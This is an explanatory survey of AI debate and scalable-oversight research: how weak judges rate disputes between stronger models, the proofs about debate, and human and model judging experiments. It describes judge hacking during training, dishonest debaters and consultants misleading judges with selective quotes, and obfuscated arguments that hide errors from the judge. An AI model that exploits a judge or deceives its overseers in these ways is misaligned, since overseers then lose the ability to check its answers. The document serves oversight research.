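# How a weaker judge can settle factual disputes between AI systems

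## What the judge decides and how accuracy is measured

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on questions their supervisors cannot answer unaided. In several of its methods, one AI system gives an answer, another disputes it, and a judge who knows less than either decides whether the answer is right. The judge may be a person or a smaller model.

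In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built 100 disputes out of technical developments that most people know little about. In one, two models disagree about American policy toward supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The first says the policy was about exploratory research, since no such aircraft had yet gone into service. The second correctly says that a market already existed and the policy restricted it. Both accounts sound plausible, so a judge who has never heard of Concorde and can't look it up cannot tell from general knowledge which model is right.

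*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two uses for verdicts on such disputes. In training, the verdict becomes the model's reward, and the model shifts toward whatever the judge accepts. Once the model is in use, the verdict is a check that can stop a false answer before somebody acts on it. Accepting a false answer at this stage lets one error through, whereas accepting one in training teaches the model to produce more like it.

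### Roles and protocols

The generator (some papers call it the proposer, or Alice) is the model that gives the disputed answer. The critic examines that answer and may object to it, and the judge gives the verdict. The judge usually rules on the answer, not the reasoning behind it. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics problems in which a solution with an incorrect step still counts as correct if the final answer is right. This makes the judge's job harder, because even when a critic points to a genuine flaw, the judge still has to work out, perhaps from scratch, whether the final answer is correct.

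In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue before the judge, who reads the exchange and decides. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses three rounds by default. In a simultaneous debate, both models see only the earlier rounds when they write each speech. In a sequential debate, the second speaker also sees the first speaker's speech from the current round, and so gets the last word. The judge sees only the speeches, not any private reasoning the models do before them.

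In consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it for a few rounds before deciding. In direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the candidate answers, and picks one. This baseline matters because the judge may already know the answer. If 70% of judges would have picked the true account of supersonic policy without help, a debate that leaves 70% of them right has not improved their accuracy. Carro and colleagues make the same comparison by asking each judge for an opinion before and after the debate.

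The judge's task varies between experiments. In many, the judge chooses between two candidate answers, one of which is right. In others, the judge accepts or rejects a single answer, which makes the term "direct answering" ambiguous. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a similar name for a test in which a model solves the problem from scratch. The paper's nearest equivalent to an unaided verdict is a condition in which the judge sees only the problem and the generator's answer.

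Experimenters also differ on whether the models may pick a side. With assigned positions, the experimenter tells each model which answer to defend, whether or not it is true. With open positions, the model defends the answer it would have given anyway. In the open debate that Kenton and colleagues designed in 2024, only one debater chooses, and the other has to take the opposite side. Elasky and colleagues go further and let the critic agree with the generator.

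In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues ran each consultancy question twice, once with the consultant assigned to defend the right answer and once with it assigned to defend the wrong one, so the judge's only source of help argued for the wrong answer half the time. If *a* is the share of cases in which the judge believes a consultant who defends the right answer, and *b* is the share in which the judge disbelieves one who defends the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/2. A judge who trusts every consultant has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 and scores 50%, the same as guessing at random, however capable the consultant is.

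In a debate, that judge would at least hear the case for the right answer every time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore think a win over assigned consultancy proves rather little, since it shows only that hearing two sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues had themselves called assigned consultancy a weak baseline, but they ran it because it imitates a worst case of training on human feedback, where the people giving the feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

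Open consultancy is a fairer comparison, but a judge can score well under it without checking anything. If the consultant is right 80% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says will also score 80%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this OpenTrust. They point out that because current models are already fairly truthful, it would beat any protocol that pairs a weak judge with strong models, even though it provides no oversight.

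### Missing evidence and missing ability

A judge can be weaker than the models because it lacks the evidence, or because it has the evidence and is worse at using it.

In a hidden-source setting, the debaters can read the decisive text but the judge cannot. Typically there is an article, a question about it and two possible answers. The debaters quote passages, and software checks each quotation against the article so the judge knows the words appear there. A passage that passes this check is called a verified quote. The software does not check whether the passage means what the debater claims or whether the next sentence contradicts it.

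In a visible-source setting, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable, as when a smaller model checks a larger model's code. The supersonic dispute also belongs here, since the debaters know more than the judge but no document is withheld. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues create the capability gap by giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge.

The choice of setting limits what an experiment can show. Hiding the text guarantees a gap between debaters and judge, at least where the judge cannot guess the answer from the question. But any benefit may come from the debaters passing along evidence that the judge could have read in the article. Kenton and colleagues also argued in 2024 that the eventual gap between people and very capable AI will extend to reasoning and factual knowledge, which hiding an article does not reproduce. Experiments with visible sources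 come closer to that situation, but the gap in them is harder to establish. Carro and colleagues, for example, rely on benchmark rankings to show that their debaters are stronger than their model judges, and they concede that the difference is narrow for the better judges.

### Scoring the verdicts

All these experiments need questions with known answers so that researchers can check the judge's verdicts. This is a limitation, because people would most want a judge for questions without known answers.

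When the judge accepts or rejects single answers, there are four possible outcomes. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts and FN the number of right answers the judge rejects. Let TN be the number of wrong answers the judge rejects and FP the number of wrong answers the judge accepts. Each case counted in FP is a false acceptance. The usual measures are then:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
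- False acceptance rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- F1 on right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 on wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)
- Macro-F1 = the plain average of the two F1 scores
- Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

F1 on right answers is high only if the judge accepts most of the right answers and most of what it accepts is right. F1 on wrong answers measures rejections in the same way. MCC is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the judge does no better than chance.

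Suppose a generator gives 100 answers and 80 of them are right. Judge A accepts all 100. Judge B accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 20% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.51 |

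Judge A's F1 is 160/180 (0.89) on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for an average of 0.44. Its MCC works out to 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. Judge B's F1 is 128/148 (0.86) on right answers and 32/52 (0.62) on wrong ones, for an average of 0.74. Its MCC is 960/1,866, or 0.51.

Judge A, an example of OpenTrust, accepts every answer, so its 80% accuracy only reflects how often the generator was right. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from Judge B, who did tell some right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because a judge who defaults to one verdict can score well on accuracy whenever that verdict is usually correct. But a macro-F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were right. A judge who rejected all 100 answers would have a macro-F1 of 0.17, compared with Judge A's 0.44, although both would have an MCC of 0 because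 neither tells right answers from wrong ones.

Neither measure reflects which mistake is worse. Judge B accepts 4 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones, and whether that is a good balance depends on the use. Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances are worse in training because they teach the model that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward.

Much of this trouble disappears when the judge picks between two answers and the right one appears equally often on each side. Every mistake then both accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one, and a judge that always picks the same side scores 50%, so plain accuracy is an adequate measure.

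Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to score the protocol by the incentive it gives the model. Their measure, the agent score difference, is log *p*(true) − log *p*(false), where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score difference is about 0.29, and the model does better by telling the truth. Under OpenTrust, the judge believes whatever the model argues, so both probabilities are 1 and the score difference is 0, even when the model is honest.

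### When the models exploit the judge

Each of these scores measures a judge on one particular set of answers, and training changes the answers. Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer that a judge accepted during a training run. A word problem asked how many pictures three people drew in total. The generator correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge was a larger model with no answer key.

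A judge that accepts a wrong answer has made a false acceptance, and if the reward follows the judge's verdict, training favours whatever kind of wrong answer the judge tends to miss. Any such scheme assumes that the verdict tracks whether the answer is correct, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) disputes that assumption. The blog post version of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also gives a reason to expect the problem, which is that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. Human judges may have different weaknesses, such as beliefs they already hold.

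Critics can also fool the judge, by persuading it to reject correct answers. This is one reason to use MCC, which falls whichever side fools the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) treat a fall in MCC during training as their sign of hacking. A low false acceptance rate on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence that the judge can withstand a model that has had thousands of attempts to get past it.

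Researchers have studied these protocols by training models on the judge's verdicts, and by leaving the models unchanged and counting how often human or model judges get the answer right. Theorists instead assume ideal debaters and a judge with limited time, and prove what such a judge could decide correctly.

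## What proofs show about weak judges

A judge who can check only one small claim can still settle a large dispute if the debaters keep narrowing it until they disagree only about that claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) built their proposal in *AI safety via debate* on this idea. In their example, two debaters advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, rather than compare beaches, temperatures and every other destination.

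Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues make that the central claim of their proposal and say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a particular setting. The proofs show what the debaters and the judge would have to be like for it to hold.

### Narrowing by halves

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. The honest debater says 50,000 and the dishonest one says 50,100. The judge can look up any number on the list but has no time to add them all.

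Each debater now states the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512, and these have to add up to the total that debater gave. The dishonest debater's total is 100 too high, so the two must disagree about the sum of at least one half. They split that half in the same way and repeat. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, the judge looks it up, and whoever misstated it loses. The judge has done twenty additions (two per split) and one lookup, whereas summing the list would have taken 1,023 additions. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below some limit, with the judge checking whether one number is prime at the end.

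The judge never has to work out which half contains the error, because the judge can see where the debaters' figures differ. If the judge had to choose the right half at every split and was right 95% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60% (assuming the mistakes are independent and nobody can undo them). To get the whole verdict right 95% of the time, the judge would have to be right 99.5% of the time at each split. A list of about a million numbers takes twenty splits, and a judge who was right 95% of the time at each split would get them all right only 36% of the time.

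The judge also has to decide the debate on the last number, the only one it has seen out of 1,024, even though that number is almost no evidence about the total. The verdict makes sense only if each debater would have caught the other's false statements along the way. Early in training, neither model can add reliably, so this assumption is false, and the model that loses on the last number may well have been right about the total. But if the judge instead picked the more plausible total, the models would have no reason to break the sum down.

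### The PSPACE theorem

To turn this into a theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a model can give it a piece of evidence *x* to check, it can also answer the questions in NP, whose answers are easy to verify even when they are hard to find.

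Adding an opponent takes the judge further. With one statement from each side, the judge can settle questions of the form

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

or in words, whether Alice can say something (*x*) about the question (*q*) that no reply from Bob (*y*) can defeat. Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go belongs to this class, and so does simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

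The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that the right answer wins under optimal play. Optimal play assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning move. The judge is weak but applies *H* without mistakes, and *H* has to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. They take from it that a judge's limited ability need not limit the system.

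### Obfuscated arguments

Unlimited computing power turned out to be the most troublesome of these assumptions. In the sum example, the honest debater can add up any part of the list, so it always knows which half the liar got wrong. But in other disputes, an honest debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error.

Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 and illustrated it with prime numbers. Let *x* be the product of two very large primes. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that *x* is not prime, but it does not produce the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them, which is why RSA encryption works. A dishonest debater claims that *x* is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and asserts of each interval that it contains no factor of *x*. One of those assertions must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which, because it cannot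 find a factor. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen interval again and repeats the claim.

An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing an error that neither the honest side nor the judge can locate. The judge cannot tell an honest critic who fails to find the error from a dishonest critic who is objecting to a sound argument. A critic who picks at random among ten subclaims in each of five rounds would reach the error in one debate out of 100,000.

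The difficulty also occurs outside number theory. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation arose without prompting in the experiments Barnes reported. They take this as a sign that debates may tend toward obfuscation in some settings.

### Writing the argument out in full

One remedy is to ban the long chain of splits. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol in which the generator writes out every step of its reasoning, the critic points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can therefore go through the whole argument line by line. The dishonest debater in the prime-number dispute would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which is impossible for a number hundreds of digits long.

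"Doubly efficient" means that neither the honest debater nor the judge needs unlimited resources. The protocol guarantees that the judge accepts a right answer defended by an honest generator with probability above ½, and a wrong answer opposed by an honest critic with probability below ½. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power and the honest side can do only a polynomial amount of work. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two probabilities. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument gets, so a rater could read a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract to supervise a model that drafts them.

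Complexity theorists had already shown that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of very hard claims without an opponent. But their main theorems apply to tasks with exact mathematical definitions, and do not hold in general once the task includes a black box, such as a person's opinion on whether a clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by making two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover and looks for protocols that still work when the computation consults a black box.

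Doubly-efficient debate requires long arguments. A model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. This loses much of the advantage of the sum example, in which the debaters spelled out only the part in dispute.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the splitting but changes what the critic has to do. The critic no longer needs to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The generator plays the prover, the critic plays the estimator, and a debate runs as follows:

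1. The generator answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic gives its probability that the answer is yes.
2. The generator breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The generator picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until it is small enough for the judge to settle.

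The generator starts with a small reward that depends on whether its answer agrees with the critic's opening estimate. It can earn more in each round by showing that the critic's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next, and in the last round by showing that they disagree with the judge. The critic loses whatever the generator gains.

Suppose the generator splits the possible factors of *x* into ten intervals, exactly one of which contains a factor, and claims that each interval contains none. The critic knows from the quick test that *x* is not prime, but it doesn't know where the factor is. It can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. These answers together imply that *x* is not prime, so the critic has not contradicted itself. The generator doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick a true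 subclaim, and the critic's 90% will be off by only 0.1. After another split, the error is about 0.01. The generator's reward is proportional to the error, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

A dishonest critic could abuse this by assigning low probabilities to many good subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the generator's argument to survive small errors, a condition they call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion flips with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim flips with probability at most ε.

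For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) are wrong, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one wrong study among them would overturn the claim, and ρ = 50. In a mathematical proof with *q* steps that all have to hold, ρ = *q*.

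In a debate of *d* rounds, an honest generator that can answer all its own subclaims, and has a ρ-stable way of arranging them, is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) whatever the critic does. If a generator gives the right answer only a fraction *p* of the time, some critic can hold its average reward to *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) plus a small margin. Against such a critic, a generator that is right 70% of the time can expect at most about 70% of the honest reward, and that difference should push it toward honesty. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal.

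Stability affects only the first part. If the argument is unstable, an honest critic can still defeat a wrong answer, but some correct arguments will also fail. This can happen even when both models have identified them as correct, because the protocol cannot distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to software that checks proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

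They also disclose that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who then joined as authors found and fixed the error. The revised version dates from July 2026, so people who cite the 2025 result may be using the faulty definition.

In the corrected theorem, the computing the critic needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. For the ten intervals above, that factor is about a billion. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so the judge can still be wrong on any particular one. Perhaps most important for anyone who wants to use the protocol, the proof shows only that a good critic exists. It builds the critic with a learning procedure that needs access to the truth at every step, so nobody could run that procedure. The proof doesn't establish whether ordinary training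 would find such a critic.

### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried ordinary training. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The generator and the critic both started as the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge was a much stronger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash), which checked each final subclaim several times and took a majority vote. They updated the critic after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the generator after every fifth batch, using reinforcement learning on its reward.

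Neither model learned much. The critic's accuracy fluctuated around 60% and did not improve. The generator's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Runs with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters went no better, though the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the generator's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The critic rated all of them at close to 50%, although it had the passage in its prompt.

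Guan and Hou say that this failure does not refute the theory, but they think it comes from a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theorem and the way models learn from gradients, not just from the models being small. It's hard to see how their experiment could separate these causes, because the theorem requires a generator that can break a claim into sensible subclaims and answer them, and their generators couldn't. They acknowledge that they kept the debates short and never tested a deliberately obfuscated argument, so their runs leave open whether the protocol would stop one. They did find that the reward gave weak models very little to learn from, even with a judge far more capable than the debaters.

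### How much the judge has to inspect

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity, a measure of the judge's workload, as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

The judge needs to read surprisingly few bits. Suppose a circuit with *s* logic gates could compute the answer. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, that comes to 23 bits. The same method works on the judge's own reasoning, since a debater can write that out too and let the opponent challenge one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues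 use this method to show that a judge can settle any problem that debate can efficiently decide (formally, PSPACE/poly) after reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits.

These debaters are again all-powerful, and the transcript can be far longer than the part the judge reads. The result shows how little a judge would have to check if the opponent could always find the error, but the opponent can't find the error in an obfuscated argument.

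*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with that case using a simpler protocol than prover-estimator debate. The generator breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic can then either win immediately by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors in a few subclaims, or pick a subclaim for the next round.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers support it, and the generator says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the generator must have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it listed as supportive. A critic who picks one of the listed papers at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false subclaim, even without knowing which ones are false. If the generator had listed only 50 papers out of 99, the critic would instead object that the argument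 is too sensitive to a single error.

The 4 here is the same ρ as before. Over *d* rounds, the critic's chance of exposing a lie is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates on the same question would expose a lie with at least 95% probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, the bottom of the tree would contain almost a million subclaims to check.

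Prover-estimator debate covers the same class of problems, but Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee. It holds for each question separately instead of on average, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. They expect this to make training more stable, since the critic doesn't need a strategy tailored to one generator. They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can work with substantially fewer than ρ^*d* queries. Extending debate to more delicate arguments will therefore require assumptions about how people judge.

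### Judges who make mistakes

In most of these models, the judge cannot be wrong about the final claim because the judge's answer defines the truth. Real judges make mistakes even on small claims. The model judge in Wang's training run, for instance, missed a simple addition error.

Even rare mistakes by the judge can make a protocol that relies on repetition much less reliable. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of final claims, and an honest generator defends a true answer in the 190 debates above. If one lost debate is enough for the judge to reject the answer, the generator will lose at least one about 85% of the time, so the judge will reject most true answers. Allowing a few losses would help, but then it would be hard to tell an honest generator who loses 1% of debates from a dishonest one who loses 2.5%.

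A majority vote among several judges, which Irving and colleagues suggested, can at least reduce random mistakes. If three independent judges who are each 95% reliable voted at every split in the sum example, the chance of getting all ten splits right would rise from 60% to about 93%. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate proves a theorem that allows human judgement to vary at random, and its authors verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

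None of this helps if the judges share a mistake, and debaters have an incentive to look for shared mistakes. Irving and colleagues saw something like this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and each committed to a digit. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. The classifier identified 59.4% of the images correctly from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in debate, even though the researchers counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. But debate also picked out the classifier's weak spots. Its mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, whereas the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

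Irving and colleagues worried most about human judges' belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They infer from the PSPACE theorem that, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice, but they don't know whether people are above that level. Debaters can also narrow a dispute to a small claim that the judge still can't assess, such as one step of a proof in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Ambiguous wording lets a debater change what an earlier statement meant, and cross-examination is one remedy.

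A judge can also reason perfectly but be unable to take in enough facts to settle a question. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this in a model they call feature debate. Each statement reveals one true fact about the world, and the judge updates on it correctly but can take in only a limited number of facts. Although nobody can lie about a fact, the debaters may gain by confusing the judge or by stalling. For example, the answer might depend on whether an odd number of ten claims are true, where each claim is as likely to be true as false. A judge who has learned whether nine of them are true is as uncertain as at the start, so a debater with the wrong answer loses nothing if time runs out before the tenth is revealed.

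In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what it would take to rely on debate in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use, and theirs is for a model trained through debate. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Because of judge hacking, it would not be enough for the judge's average accuracy on small claims to be high. The developer would need evidence that debaters can't find and exploit the judge's remaining mistakes. The theorems don't provide that evidence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement among the problems they leave to future protocols.

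## Experiments with hidden and with visible evidence

Most early experiments on whether debate helps real judges used QuALITY, the reading test on which Guan and Hou later tried to train a generator and a critic. Most of its passages are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has four possible answers, of which the experimenters kept the right one and a tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the story, but the judge gets little or no time with it. Because the stories are invented, the judge can rarely answer from general knowledge.

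### Judges who could skim the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one. Each wrote at most 500 characters and picked one to three short passages as support. A writer earned 10 cents for every judge who accepted a right answer and 50 cents for every one who accepted a wrong answer, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

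The 194 judges were crowd workers who had 90 seconds with each story. For each question, they saw the story alone, the story with the passages both writers had picked, or the story with the passages and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that hurried readers often chose and that careful readers rated the most tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the passages, and 71.7% when they had the arguments too. Accuracy followed the same order on the remaining questions. The passages helped, but adding the arguments did not help and may have done slight harm. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

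The two writers had worked separately, so neither had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether rebuttals would help. They hired ten writers to attack the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the better half of a larger pool, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the passages, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of these differences was statistically significant. A stronger incentive to abstain when unsure reduced the share of wrong answers in every condition, but the arguments still made no clear difference.

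In the second study and in the closest comparison in the first, judges saw the same quoted passages whether or not they also saw arguments. Both studies are therefore fair tests of whether argument adds anything to well-chosen evidence. They are less informative about a judge who cannot check anything, because a person who can skim the story has little reason to rely on someone else's account of it.

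### Hiding the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story at all. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge then gave a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or asked for another round. A consultant had twice as much space, so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

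The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who ended 80% confident in one answer after two extra rounds would score −0.42 if that answer was right and −2.42 if it was wrong. A judge who declared 50–50 at the outset would score −1.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest accuracy judges could reach was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous. Judges also saw less of the story in debates, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

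The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracies. Debates averaged −0.89, only slightly better than a judge would score by always answering 50–50, and consultancies averaged −1.24, which is worse. This is partly because judges were overconfident. When they ended a debate at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. The comparison between debate and consultancy is also imperfect, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the mix of debaters changed over those months.

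Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Human judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. It quoted 127 characters of new text per round of debate, against 362 for the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also poor at defending wrong answers. It fooled the judge in 13% of the consultancies where it did so, against 40% for human consultants, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

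A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear benefit from model debaters. A newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each speech. A second copy of the model, which had not read the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and debates and consultancies were each limited to 900 words in total. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

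| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Direct answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over direct answering for both human and model judges. The human figure is rough, because the 60% accuracy for people answering directly comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, and Khan and colleagues calculated that debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. Human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters during the debate.

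### Verified quotes

Khan and colleagues had debaters put markers around each quote, and software labelled it as verified if it matched the story exactly and unverified otherwise. They instructed the judge to trust only verified quotes, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones too. Michael and colleagues highlighted genuine quotes in yellow.

Without such a check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a scene, and a judge who had never seen the story would have no way to find out. Partway through the project, before the final test, Khan and colleagues sent their 21 human judges a questionnaire. Of the 16 who replied, 13 (81%) said they relied mostly on quotes to decide.

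Khan and colleagues also measured how much the quotes contributed, with GPT-4 Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument helped the debater with the wrong answer mislead the judge more than it helped the other debater explain. The researchers still kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find a debate made only of quotations unnatural to read.

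A verified quote can still mislead. One question in the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer is the same except that the recipients are bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the line in which the ship says that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer with the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters would want captives in good condition. A program that checked the wording would have accepted the quote in both arguments. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. It included another line, in which the ship explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

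A judge who had seen only the first line could not have known that the second one existed. Consultants exploited this. Khan and colleagues read through the wrong verdicts in their main test. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in one, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. If questioning turns up nothing, the judge cannot tell whether the consultant is honest or hiding something. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage, but only if it finds it. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had made poor use of the evidence, usually by choosing the wrong quotes.

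### How judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues made a similar catalogue for their human debaters. One wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. At the accuracies they report, each column covers only about 25 verdicts, so a difference of a few points amounts to one or two verdicts.

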